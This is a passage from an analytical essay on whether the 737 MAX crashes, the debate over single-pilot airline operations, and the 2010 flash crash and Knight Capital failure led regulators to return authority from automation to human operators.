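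MCAS stayed on the aircraft. The FAA stated that the MAX would not meet the regulations without it, and Boeing's *737 Updates* still lists it as a required function. The aircraft can evidently fly without MCAS, since the new software switches it off whenever the sensors disagree. Boeing's test pilots also flew turns at up to about twice the force of gravity with the wider trim system off, and JATR noted no unsafe behaviour. Removing MCAS permanently would still have required a different way of making the column heavy enough, or an exemption from the rule. It also would not have ended automatic trimming during manual flight, because the previous 737 generation already had a system that does this to keep speed stable.

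One change returned a small part of the task to pilots. According to Boeing's *Additional Updates*, the autopilot now disconnects when the aircraft becomes significantly slow, which alerts the crew to recover speed by hand. Boeing lists this among the issues that came up during the review but did not directly relate to the accidents. The change is about as limited as the European rule on re-engaging the autopilot after an airspeed failure. It also creates the kind of sudden handover that went wrong on flight 447, although here the speed displays should be working and the required action is clear.

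### The 2020 law and the argument over alerts

In December 2020 the US Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which added requirements for safety assessments and for evaluating how crews interact with aircraft. It also set a deadline for meeting a modern cockpit alerting standard, which became the most contentious part of the act for Boeing. The 737's alerting system is old, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR) had already noted in 2019 that it was not designed to meet all the requirements of the latest alerting rule.

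Two more versions, the short MAX 7 and the long MAX 10, were still awaiting approval when the deadline arrived in December 2022. According to *US FAA to review Boeing cockpit alerting system for MAX 10*, a report in Air Freight News, Congress waived the deadline for both on condition that airlines later retrofit safety improvements. The aviation blog Gate Checked says the reason was to keep the cockpit the same across the 737 family. This argument has some merit, because pilots who switch between versions could confuse two sets of alerts. But it favours the oldest design in a family indefinitely, and the NTSB had complained about confusing alerts.

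The waiver required an improved angle-of-attack system and a means of silencing false stall and overspeed warnings. Before the MAX returned to service, one regulator had asked Boeing to improve the sensor data but had not made this a condition of its return. The 2022 amendment made the improvement compulsory for all versions.

Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) describes the system's five software monitors, which check whether each angle-of-attack sensor behaves as physically expected. The monitors are needed because comparing two sensors can reveal that one is wrong but not which one. At take-off, for example, a sensor's vane should briefly swing to a high value, then settle near zero once the aircraft has gathered speed. A vane hit by a bird may jump to a very high reading and lose its heating current. If a sensor fails a check, the software blocks its data or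 substitutes a default value, and the pilots' main displays show "AOA FAIL" and the side at fault.

Boeing's engineers searched several million flight records and concluded that the monitors would have caught every past sensor failure they found. This is encouraging, but the designers were testing their own work, and they presumably knew the typical failures when they wrote the checks. They also planned for a failure that the monitors miss by giving pilots a switch that turns off the stick shaker. Canada's regulator had demanded the switch because the shaker's noise and vibration made it harder to fly the aircraft safely. The switch gives pilots a new power to overrule the automation when they judge it to be wrong.

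The FAA certified the MAX 7 on 3 August 2026, with changes to its flight-control software and alerting (FAA, 2026). The MAX 10 followed on 20 October, and *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) described it as the first commercial aircraft certified under the full requirements of the 2020 law. The MAX 10's approval triggered two deadlines set out in the FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025). From October 2027, the agency may not issue an airworthiness certificate for any newly built MAX without the required safety enhancements, and from October 2029, almost eleven years after the Lion Air crash, no MAX may fly without them. Until then, airlines may keep flying older aircraft whose crews must work through a long checklist when a sensor fails.

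Government inspectors also regained a role, but only temporarily. The FAA took over final approval of each new MAX in 2019. It gave Boeing back the right to grant this approval more than six years after the crashes, according to Value the Markets' *FAA restores Boeing's ability to certify Max jets for flight*. The change paused Boeing's power to approve its own aircraft and did not concern cockpit automation.

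### Better software or better-informed pilots?

Someone who favours automation could reasonably object that the pilots' role is beside the point, because the fault lay in Boeing's software and better software fixed it. The sensor data support this objection. The left and right sensor readings differed by about 20 degrees on both Lion Air flights and 59 degrees on the Ethiopian one. The new software switches MCAS off when they differ by more than 5.5 degrees, and that check alone would almost certainly have disabled it on all three flights before it moved the stabiliser. More practice at hand-flying might have helped the crews a little, but it could not have made the elevators stronger than the stabiliser. Steve Dickson, then head of the FAA, said on the day the grounding ended that the changes and the training made a repeat "impossible". He was probably right about that exact sequence of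 events, although the same agency had approved the original design.

The opposing view is that pilots remain the backstop for whatever the designers miss. The crew of the first Lion Air flight had never heard of MCAS, but they saved the aircraft by noticing what it was doing and cutting power to the stabilizer trim motor. Two other crews had much the same fault and died, the second of them four months after the FAA had told pilots what to do. Saving one flight in three is a strong reason to keep people in the cockpit, but it is a very poor basis for certifying an aircraft. Relying on pilots in this way is also hard on them, since people tend to blame the crew after a crash. The NTSB said explicitly that its recommendations did not analyse what the accident crews had done.

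The software fix seems clearly right for MCAS. The repaired aircraft still needs pilots to deal with false stall warnings and bad speed readings, and to fly without MCAS once the computers have switched it off. But they now have more time to respond and don't have to fight the aircraft as hard. Most of the authority they gained came from limits on the software, and they do no more of the flying than before.

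The change after the 737 MAX crashes is better described as a partial return of authority to pilots than as a reversal. Pilots have been able to overpower MCAS with the column for six years, but MCAS still trims the aircraft whenever its conditions arise. By Boeing's account, most crews will probably never see that happen, so they are likely to use their regained authority only in the simulator.

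## Did the crashes keep the second pilot on board?

The repaired 737 MAX still needs two pilots, as does every other large airliner. European rules require two on any commercial flight by a jet or by an aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. In recent years manufacturers have asked regulators to relax this requirement. Their proposals would eliminate the second pilot's post, so they are the most direct test in aviation of whether famous crashes protect operators from automation.

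### Two plans for flying with one pilot

EASA, the European regulator, has studied two proposals. In extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), both pilots would be at the controls for take-off and landing, but during the cruise one would leave to sleep while the other flew alone. In single-pilot operations (SiPO), one pilot would fly alone for the whole flight.

Airlines already do something close to eMCO. One pilot may nap for up to 45 minutes while the other flies, then must wait 20 minutes before taking the controls. On long flights, airlines carry extra pilots so the crew can rest in turns, as on flight 447. eMCO would extend the solo periods to about two and a half hours. It was meant to reduce the number of pilots on long-haul flights.

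Airbus and the French manufacturer Dassault applied to EASA for approval of solo cruising between 2019 and 2022, according to Travel Tomorrow, which reported that it could start as soon as 2027 or 2028. AVweb's *Proposal Launched For Single-Pilot Airline Ops During Cruise Flight Phase* gave the manufacturers' reasons as pilot shortages and better rest on long flights. It also reported in February 2023 that EASA would not pursue full single-pilot flying by 2030 but was considering solo cruising. AviTrader reported that this would have applied only to the most advanced aircraft, such as the Airbus A350 and potentially the Boeing 787 and 777X. Some airline bosses want to go further. Michael O'Leary of Ryanair has said he would like one pilot to fly the company's 737s, according to FLYER's *EASA report undermines single pilot airline ops... for now*.

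### What the Dutch study found

EASA commissioned a study from a group led by NLR, the Dutch aerospace centre, and published the results in June 2025. In *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) asked whether solo cruising could be as safe as flying with two pilots throughout. They described what a crew of two does in situations ranging from routine radio calls to a fire on board, then worked out what would change if one pilot were asleep. They drew on published research, interviews with manufacturers, a large survey of European pilots and two simulator experiments. The A320 experiment examined fatigue, boredom and sleep inertia (grogginess after waking), and the A350 experiment examined normal flight and equipment failures.

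The hardest hazard to address was a pilot becoming unfit to fly. Today the other pilot usually notices. In a 1971 experiment in which pilots simulated subtle incapacitation, their colleagues took 90 seconds on average to detect it. The NLR team found no single instrument that could measure every kind of incapacitation, and doubted that eye trackers would work reliably in all lighting or through sunglasses. A cabin attendant could check on the pilot every 15 minutes, but might easily arrive too late, and cargo flights may have no cabin crew.

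*Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025), the companion study of whole-flight solo operations, cites US figures from the 1980s that show how much a second pilot can matter. On scheduled airline flights, 51 pilots became incapacitated, and each time the other pilot recovered the aircraft. On charter and similar flights, there were 32 such cases and 32 deaths, all of them on single-pilot flights. Charter aircraft of that period had far less automation than an A350, so the difference would probably be smaller now, but someone or something would still have to land the aircraft if its only pilot became incapacitated.

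Fatigue was a problem for the pilot who stayed awake. In the A320 experiment, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the solo period, and several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep. This weakens the argument that eMCO would give crews better rest, because one pilot's sleep may leave the other less alert.

A second pilot who has just been woken may not be able to help right away, because sleep inertia, the grogginess after waking, can last up to 35 minutes. Under the trial procedure, a woken pilot had to wait before getting involved, but most participants found this hard to do and thought it unrealistic to expect a captain to sit out an emergency. If the cabin suddenly lost pressure at 35,000 feet, the sleeping pilot would have about 15 seconds to wake up, understand the problem and put on an oxygen mask. The captain of flight 447, who was also resting when the trouble began,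 returned within two minutes but never identified the stall.

A lone pilot also has nobody to check decisions. During a simulated medical emergency, one participant made an error in choosing a diversion airport and corrected it only after the second pilot returned and they went through the decision together. Healthy pilots go a little over two hours between toilet breaks, but the planned solo period was longer and the lone pilot could not leave the seat.

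Some results favoured the manufacturers. Pilots rated the workload of flying alone as comfortable, and crews handled an engine fire as well after an interrupted solo period as on a normal flight. But the second pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire started, and few crews took part.

Rutten and colleagues concluded that nobody could currently demonstrate that solo cruising is as safe as cruising with two pilots, which is different from showing that it is dangerous. The researchers could not assess whether the manufacturers' promised systems for monitoring the pilot and helping with failures would work, because the manufacturers had not given them the details. Better equipment or more disclosure could therefore change the conclusion.

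Flying the whole way with one pilot is a much harder problem. If the only pilot collapsed during take-off or landing, the aircraft would have to detect it almost instantly and fly itself to safety. Rutten and colleagues note that such an aircraft would be nearly autonomous, leaving the pilot to watch it for hours and then make a difficult decision without warning. A pilot on the ground could help, but giving every flight its own ground pilot would be no better than keeping two on board. A ground pilot handling several flights would also face boredom followed by sudden overload, and would depend on a radio link that might fail or be attacked.

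### Did anyone cite the crashes?

At least five crashes could have influenced the decision. They include flight 447 and the two 737 MAX accidents, as well as Germanwings flight 9525, which a co-pilot deliberately flew into a mountain in 2015 after locking the captain out of the cockpit, and Air India flight 171, which crashed just after take-off from Ahmedabad on 12 June 2025. The NLR reports mention none of them in their hazard analyses or conclusions, and EASA doesn't mention them in its summary. EASA bases its position on incapacitation, fatigue, sleep inertia, cross-checks and physiological needs.

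The unions' silence about the crashes is more surprising. In August 2025, the international federations of pilots (IFALPA), transport workers (ITF) and air traffic controllers (IFATCA) submitted a paper to the UN's civil aviation agency. *Extended Minimum Crew Operations* refers to many incidents in which it took two or more pilots to recover from a malfunction, but names no accident. One likely reason is that Flight 447 had three pilots and each MAX that crashed had two, so an advocate of smaller crews could reply that the extra pilots did not prevent the crashes.

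The Air India crash can't have caused the original delay, because in January 2025 EASA had already postponed its decision from 2027, as Goytia (2025) reported in *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*. NLR dated its reports 5 June, a week before the crash. The older accidents evidently hadn't deterred Airbus and Dassault, which applied a decade or more after flight 447 and at least four years after Germanwings, during a period that included most of the MAX's grounding.

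The crashes may still have had an indirect influence. One of the study's scenarios is an unexpected change in airspeed, in which the autopilot might disconnect, several alerts could appear at once, and a startled pilot would have nobody to check their response. This is very close to what happened on flight 447. The study also treats mental health as part of the incapacitation problem, and EASA wants any future cockpit to protect against security threats. Both concerns fit Germanwings, where the danger was that one pilot was alone. But specialists worried about lone pilots and automation surprises for other reasons too, so it is impossible to say how much of the concern came from the accidents.

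Union opposition is easier to trace, though mostly in how EASA publicised the work. According to EASA's *Final report on stakeholder engagement* (2025), the subject was "very sensitive" from the start and drew growing attention from unions. In September 2023 the agency asked the project to stop updating and promoting its website. The project also dropped its plan for a LinkedIn account, stayed away from public events and drafted answers to frequently asked questions because of "rising criticism". Airport Technology reported that the unions influenced the decision itself. They may have affected its timing. Pilots' associations sat on the study's consultation group, but so did the manufacturers Airbus, Dassault and Embraer.

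Missing technology seems to be the main reason the second pilot is still there. EASA had made equal safety a condition, and the manufacturers could not yet meet it. The gaps in monitoring and cross-checking would have remained even without the five crashes. EASA might have been more willing to accept a trial or a partial exemption if the unions had not been involved.

### Where a second pilot did return

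US regulators recently restored a second pilot in some business jets, and in this case they did cite crashes. Since 1984 the FAA had issued exemptions that let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citations designed for two. The FAA's *Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions* (2026) ended this practice in September. Its evidence included a May 2025 crash that killed six people on board and another accident that December, both still under investigation.

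The FAA began its review in 2024 after learning that some training companies were working under other companies' exemptions, not in response to the crashes. It found missing and falsified records, and 13 of 14 exemption holders in one category lost their exemptions or failed to get them extended. It also found that, when flown by one pilot, the two-pilot Citations had about twice the accident rate of similar Cessna jets approved for one pilot. This suggests that the exempted aircraft were riskier to fly alone, but does not show how much a second pilot helps. The FAA calculated the rate per aircraft, not per hour flown, so the comparison could be misleading if one group flew more.

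The FAA had waived the requirement for these pilots; automation had not replaced them. The case still resembles eMCO, because the agency justified the first exemption by citing lower costs, more flexibility and a lack of data showing any loss of safety. The pilots' return may also be short-lived. *Bedford Open to New Citation Single-Pilot Path* (Ryan, 2026) reported that within a month the head of the FAA, Bryan Bedford, said more training and changes to the aircraft could justify considering single-pilot flights again.

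### The smart cockpit

EASA has postponed smaller airline crews but has not rejected them. It now wants manufacturers to develop a "smart cockpit" that reduces workload, monitors pilots' alertness, detects incapacitation and guards against security threats. EASA would consider new ways of operating only after manufacturers have used this equipment with two pilots on board and shown from ordinary flights that it improves safety.

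This order of events protects the second pilot for now, but may make the post easier to cut later. Almost everything on EASA's list would help a crew of two, but a lone pilot would need it too. If the equipment works well for several years, manufacturers will have the evidence they lacked in 2025. If it often misses a drowsy pilot or raises false alarms, crews will find out while a second pilot is still there to take over.

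So far this is a pause in the further removal of operators. No pilot was brought back, because the second pilot never left, and EASA still expects to return to the question. Gilbert's *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations* also calls it a pause. It would become more than that if EASA made two pilots a permanent requirement, or if the decision due around 2030 were repeatedly delayed.

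Regulators have continued to prepare for more automation. None of the 12 new rulemaking tasks in EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS) 2026* concerns smaller crews, although one covers cockpit alerts on large aircraft. But Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency's work on AI now extends to operations in which the human is remote or absent. That work covers aviation generally and is not a plan to remove airline pilots. AVweb also reported that the FAA and EASA had agreed to speed up the introduction of automated flight-deck technology.

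### Should two pilots be permanent?

Pilots' unions want to keep the two-pilot requirement whatever the technology can do. In December 2026, the International Transport Workers' Federation announced in *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight* that it was joining a pilots' campaign against smaller crews. Unions representing nearly 16.5 million transport workers had voted in 2024 to oppose extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO) and any later cut in crew size. They argue that two pilots catch each other's mistakes, share the work in an emergency and can replace each other, and that the real purpose of eMCO is to save money.

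The NLR findings strongly support the unions' case about today's cockpits, but they cannot rule out a future machine that matches a second pilot. A better argument for keeping the second pilot permanently is that junior pilots learn by working beside experienced ones, which even a perfect incapacitation detector would not replace. IFALPA, ITF and IFATCA warn that solo flying would weaken this training just as many senior pilots retire.

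The manufacturers can reply that modern aircraft already do most of the work during the cruise, that pilots already nap in flight, and that a proper rest period is better than an improvised one. Fatigue is common. The European Cockpit Association, a pilots' group, questioned some 7,200 pilots for a survey published in October 2026 (Daleo, 2026, *Survey*). *Survey Finds Widespread Fatigue Among European Airline Pilots* (Walsh, 2026) reported that nearly 77% had experienced "microsleeps" in the cockpit during the previous four weeks. The manufacturers can cite that figure as evidence that pilots need more rest, and their opponents can cite it because a pilot who dozes off alone has no colleague awake to notice.

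The financial case for eMCO is weaker than either side suggests. Rutten and colleagues assumed that regulators would keep the existing limits on pilots' working hours, so they expected airlines to save nothing and to pay more for equipment, procedures and training. Airlines would gain mainly if regulators also allowed two pilots to work longer flights because one could sleep on the way, but the researchers found no sign that regulators planned to do so.

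## Did the 2010 flash crash and Knight Capital return trading to people?

Every large airliner still carries two pilots, but by 2010 computers did much of the hands-on work of trading. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator, described the change in *Regulation Automated Trading* (2015). A future is a contract that fixes the price of something, such as oil or a basket of shares, for a later date. For decades, people decided on trades, carried them out in crowded pits and wrote them on paper cards, so the market could move only as fast as they did. Exchanges began moving trading onto computers in 1992, and investors increasingly used programs to create and send orders.

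At trading firms, programs made the trades, while people stayed on as supervisors with final authority. They chose a program, set its limits, watched the results and could switch it off. The flash crash of May 2010 and the Knight Capital failure of August 2012 tested how useful that authority was when the programs were making thousands of trades a minute.

### Twenty minutes on 6 May 2010

The standard account of the crash is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the US stock market. Worries about Greek debt had already pushed shares down about 2.5% by 2:30 p.m. Standing offers to buy the E-Mini, a heavily traded future on the S&P 500 share index, had also shrunk since the morning, from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion.

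At 2:32 a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. It could have hired a broker, entered the orders by hand or used a program, and the joint report describes this as a choice about how much human judgement to involve. For an earlier sale of similar size, the company had combined manual trading with several programs that took account of price and time, and selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours. This time it used one program, which aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price, and finished in about 20 minutes.

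Tying sales to volume created a feedback loop. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program's sales target for the next minute would be 900. If other traders passed contracts back and forth until volume reached 50,000, the target would rise to 4,500, even though no new long-term buyer had appeared.

In the 2010 flash crash, the early buyers were probably mostly high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade very fast and rarely hold much for long. They soon started selling what they had bought, and then traded with each other. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The price fell 1.7% in roughly the same 15 seconds, and standing offers to buy dropped to less than 1% of their morning level.

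At 2:45:28 the futures exchange's software stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but the exchange would not complete any trades (Institute for Financial Markets, 2011). Some sellers withdrew, some buyers came back, and the price began to recover soon after trading resumed. Five seconds is hardly long enough for a person to read a screen and decide, so programs probably made most of those changes. The pause that ended the fall in futures was an automatic safeguard the exchange had installed before the crash.

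### What people did when the programs stopped

Trading in individual shares got worse after the futures had begun to recover, and people took over for a few minutes. Many of the firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares had programs that paused, as designed, after extreme price moves so that staff could assess the situation. The staff then had to judge whether the prices were real or a data error, how much the firm had already lost, and whether its systems could cope with the volume. They also worried that the exchanges might later cancel some trades and leave the firm with half of a position. Several firms feared that there had been a catastrophe they had not heard about.

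Many trading firms decided to trade less during the 2010 flash crash, and a significant number left the market completely. Some switched to manual trading, but had to concentrate on a few shares because they could not keep up with a nearly tenfold increase in volume. Caution made sense for each firm, but together they left some shares with no real buyers.

Sell orders for those shares were then matched against "stub quotes". Market makers, the firms that commit to offering prices continuously, used these placeholder prices to meet that commitment on paper when they did not want to trade. A stub quote might be an offer to buy at one cent or sell at $100,000, and some trades went through at those prices. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 value, but over 98% of shares traded within 10% of that value.

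After the close, the exchanges and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the brokerage industry's own regulator, agreed to cancel every trade priced at least 60% away from the earlier price. This was the most powerful human decision of the day, and it was possible only because a share trade, unlike an aircraft's descent, can be undone. The cutoff was somewhat arbitrary, since an investor who had sold at 59% below the earlier price had to accept the loss. Fear of such cancellations had also helped drive buyers away while prices were falling.

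The flash crash therefore weakens the case for having people take over in an emergency. People had the authority to intervene and used it, but trading by hand was far too slow to replace the programs that had stopped.

### Who or what caused the crash?

The joint report begins its account with the 75,000-contract sale, and many readers concluded that the sale caused the crash. The exchange that ran the futures market disagreed, saying the sale was a legitimate hedge in an already deteriorating market. It said the sale made up only 1.3% of the E-Mini's volume that day and less than 9% while the program was running.

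The regulators' own figures partly support the exchange. By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, while all long-term sellers together had sold over 80,000, net of purchases. The program must have sold its other 40,000 in the six minutes or so after the pause, more than twice as fast as before, while prices were rising. The market could evidently absorb selling at that rate when there were enough buyers. But the program had sold faster as buyers disappeared, so it probably deepened the fall even if prices would have fallen without it.

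High-frequency traders seem to have behaved much as they had on the three previous days. In a falling market, that meant competing with long-term sellers for the few buyers left. Another possible cause emerged in 2015, when US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with placing large E-Mini orders he intended to cancel. He later pleaded guilty, but how much his orders contributed to the crash remains disputed.

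None of these explanations depends on a program malfunctioning. The mutual fund's program sold 9% of volume as instructed, and the market makers' programs paused when they were supposed to, so a person checking any one of them would have found no errors.

Another argument concerned the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), which still relied partly on people. When a share's price moved too far, the NYSE suspended automatic trading in it, giving the market makers and brokers on its floor a chance to bring in more buyers. According to the regulators' *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), quoted in Euromoney's *FX comment*, trading would then "go slow and pause for a time". No other exchange did this, and the regulators suspected that it had made the crash worse.

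The suspicion that the NYSE's slow mode worsened the crash was plausible because US rules let other exchanges bypass a price that was not immediately available. When the NYSE slowed down, sell orders could go to faster exchanges with few buyers. The final report put more weight on the withdrawal of buyers and on stub quotes. Even if the slow mode did some harm, the problem seems to have been that one exchange slowed down while the rest kept going, which is little evidence of whether the people on its floor traded well.

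### Knight Capital's missed server

Knight Capital's failure two years later began with a clear human mistake. Knight, one of the largest US brokers, handled about 10% of all trading in listed US shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reconstructs what happened to SMARS, the software that sent Knight's orders to exchanges. SMARS split each customer order (the "parent") into smaller "child" orders and sent them wherever it could find shares.

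SMARS still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it bought or sold so that it would stop when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the software and did not test whether Power Peg still worked without it. The fault went unnoticed because Power Peg was not in use.

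In July 2012 Knight prepared to join a new NYSE program for small investors' orders. Its programmers wrote new code to replace Power Peg. To switch on the new code, they reused a yes-or-no setting attached to orders, called a flag, that had once activated Power Peg. A technician then failed to copy the new code to one of SMARS's eight servers. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the work, and no one did. The flag therefore activated the new code on seven servers but Power Peg on the eighth.

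When the market opened at 9:30 a.m. on 1 August, the eighth server received customer orders carrying the flag and began sending out child orders without registering that it had filled the parent orders. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the orders were complete, but did not pass this on to SMARS. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into millions of child orders and some 4 million trades in 154 stocks. That is nearly 19,000 trades per customer order, and about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and another $3.15 billion sold short. It lost more than $460 million getting out of these positions.

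People at Knight had several chances to stop this. From about 8:01 a.m., before the market opened, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff did not usually read them when they arrived. Nobody acted on them before the opening or used them afterwards to find the fault.

Senior staff noticed an unusually large position building up in one account when the market opened. Their main monitoring tool depended entirely on a person watching it. It gave no automatic warnings about the firm's exposure and did not display the account's limit, so the viewer had to know it already. On busy days it also ran late and showed wrong figures. The account held positions from several sources, so it was hard to tell where the new ones came from.

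Knight then left its technology team to find the fault while SMARS was still trading. The team reasonably suspected the new code, since the trouble had started on its first day, and removed it from the seven servers where it worked. This was the team's most damaging attempt at a fix, because those servers still contained Power Peg and the flag now activated it there too. Disconnecting SMARS from the market would have been safer than repairing it live, but Knight had given its technicians no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

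The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked it to any control that could block orders. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second that morning, so an automatic cutoff at the limit might have stopped the orders almost at once. A person with a working alarm and clear permission to shut the system down would have been much slower, but still useful. The loss averaged about $10 million a minute, so even a response after five minutes might have saved most of the money.

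The SEC criticised Knight for lacking both automated and human checks. It found that Knight should have connected its financial limits directly to its orders, and that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the failure. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to generate real prices and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without asking whether its other systems could also send out bad orders.

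### The rules that followed

Two weeks after the flash crash, Schapiro (2010), who chaired the SEC, told the US Senate that regulators and exchanges were working on a rule to pause trading in a single share if its price moved too far. In *Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton Regarding Preliminary CFTC-SEC Staff Findings*, Chilton asked for "deep breath mechanisms", brief and more standardised trading halts across markets. Circuit breakers like these, which automatically halt trading when prices move too far too fast, became the main response.

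| Measure | Date | What it requires | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses in single shares | From June 2010 | Trading stops for five minutes after a 10% move within five minutes | Automatic safeguard |
| Ban on stub quotes | Approved November 2010 | Market makers must keep their quotes reasonably close to the current price | Automatic safeguard |
| Market access rule | Proposed January 2010, adopted November 2010 | Brokers must block erroneous or excessive orders before they reach the market; the chief executive certifies the controls each year | Mainly an automatic safeguard |
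| Price bands, which replaced the single-share pauses | From April 2013 | Shares cannot trade too far from their recent average price; trading pauses if the price stays stuck at the edge of the band | Automatic safeguard |
| Market-wide circuit breakers | Tightened from April 2013 | A 7% or 13% fall in the S&P 500 normally stops share trading for 15 minutes; a 20% fall ends the day's trading | Automatic safeguard |
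| Regulation SCI | Adopted November 2014 | Exchanges and other central market systems must test their technology, plan for outages and report failures | Better upkeep; traders regained nothing |
| CFTC's Regulation Automated Trading | Proposed 2015, withdrawn 2020 | Order limits, kill switches, testing and real-time monitoring | Never took effect |
| EU rules on algorithmic trading | From January 2018 | Order limits, a kill function and real-time monitoring by people | Partial return (monitoring and authority to stop), plus automatic safeguards |

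The circuit breakers do give people time to act that they lacked in 2010. A halt of five or fifteen minutes is long enough for a trader to check the news, call a client or change a program's settings, and it applies on every exchange, so orders can't move to a faster one. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the market-wide breakers stopped US share trading on four days. But when a halt ends, the same programs usually start trading again, and the rules don't require anyone to make a decision in the meantime.

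The SEC proposed the market access rule four months before the flash crash, so neither failure inspired it. The rule had applied to Knight since July 2011, with some parts delayed until November, and the SEC penalised the firm for breaking it. Knight's compliance staff had reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they were good enough. But they had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned.

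The rule does involve a person, since the chief executive must certify the controls every year, but this achieved little at Knight. In March 2012 its chief executive signed a certificate stating that the firm had "processes" to comply, which was not what the rule required, and did not notice the error. A yearly signature is a much weaker check than the approval step on the refund desk, because the signer never sees an order.

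Regulation SCI covers exchanges and other central market systems. It would not have applied to Knight's order router, because it does not cover ordinary brokers. For them, the market access rule remained the main protection.

### Paying people to watch the programs

Two of the measures, one American and one European, would have required people to watch the screens. The CFTC had already taken the opposite approach in 2012, when it required futures brokers to use "automated means" to check orders against risk limits, on the sensible assumption that people could not do so fast enough.

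The CFTC's 2015 proposal went further. According to JD Supra's *CFTC Proposes New Regulations For Algorithmic Trading*, it would have required firms to install kill switches, test their programs before use, monitor them in real time, and designate and train staff for the work. These rules would have brought people back to trading in a modest, partial way. The CFTC did not want to reduce automated trading, and cited research finding that such trading narrows the gap between buying and selling prices.

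The cost of employing those people became an argument against the rule. The public comment *CFTC Rule 1.17, Regulation AT or Relegation AT?* quotes testimony in which J. Christopher Giancarlo, then a CFTC commissioner, complained that small firms "would have to hire additional employees to continuously monitor" their systems. Hiring them is the purpose of the rule for anyone who thinks a trading firm needs a person watching its programs, but a small firm competing with large ones could end up paying a salary to guard against a failure that may never happen.

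The industry objected more strongly to other parts, especially the provisions that would have given the regulator access to trading programs' source code. The CFTC (2016) partly retreated by reducing the layers of risk controls from three to two, limiting its own access to source code, and setting a trading-volume threshold that would have covered about 120 firms. Some critics had expected the original version to cover thousands.

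In June 2020 the CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading* (2020) withdrew both versions of the rule and rejected detailed requirements of this kind. It cited objections that the controls would overlap with existing ones and that the benefits did not justify the costs. Later that year the commission adopted broad principles that leave exchanges to decide how to prevent disruptions. Ten years after the flash crash, no CFTC rule required a trading firm to have a person watching its algorithms in real time. Many firms surely have one anyway because their own money is at risk, but the same incentive did not prevent Knight's losses.

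The European Union kept its requirement. The European Commission proposed rules on algorithmic trading in October 2011, after the flash crash but before Knight, and the detailed version has applied since January 2018. Both the trader in charge of an algorithm and separate risk-control staff must monitor it in real time while it is sending orders. Their systems must raise alerts within five seconds of a problem. The firm must also be able to cancel all its outstanding orders immediately.

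At Knight's average pace, those five seconds would have meant about 7,400 trades and $12 million in unwanted positions, which would have been bad but survivable. The European rule did more to restore human authority than anything else that followed either failure. It addresses much of what went wrong at Knight, where people saw the trouble but had no good alarm and no clear instruction to stop. But it doesn't give the people monitoring the systems any trading to do, and they might watch for years without needing to intervene.

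### Did people's share of trading recover?

If the two failures had returned trading to people, the automated share of trading should have fallen, or at least stopped growing. The best figures cover US futures. *Automated Trading in Futures Markets* (Haynes and Roberts, 2019), a paper by two CFTC economists, uses records from CME, the largest US futures exchange operator, to separate orders sent by programs from those people entered by hand. The table shows automated trading as a percentage of all volume. The earliest column comes from the CFTC's 2015 proposal.

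| Futures on | To October 2014 (about two years) | November 2014 to October 2016 | November 2016 to October 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currencies | almost 80 | 82.7 | 84.4 |
| Share indices | 62 | 71.6 | 73.7 |
| Interest rates | 67 | 66.8 | 71.2 |
| Metals | about 47 | 54.1 | 67.6 |
| Energy | about 47 | 57.5 | 66.5 |
| Farm products | at least 38 | 48.5 | 55.5 |

The first column is not strictly comparable with the other two. The CFTC described it as the share of volume with a program on at least one side of the trade, which would normally be higher than programs' share of all buying and selling. If that description is accurate, automation started lower and grew more than the table suggests.

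Between the two later periods, the automated share rose in all six groups. Across the whole market, it rose from about 65% to 70%, while manual electronic trading fell from 30% to 26%. The rest took place off the electronic platform, such as in the remaining pits. Automation grew fastest where people had still been doing more of the trading. In livestock futures, for example, the automated share rose from 46% to almost 60%.

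There were exceptions, including the E-Mini S&P 500, the contract at the centre of the flash crash. The automated share of its trading was higher in 2016–18 than in 2014–16, but within the later period trades between two programs became less common and trades involving people more common. In the E-Mini NASDAQ 100, a similar future on technology-heavy shares, the automated share fell between the two periods, even as total trading grew from 134 to 176 million contracts. Haynes and Roberts did not explain these shifts. The NASDAQ shift came in the first half of 2017, seven years after the crash, so it was probably not a delayed reaction to it.

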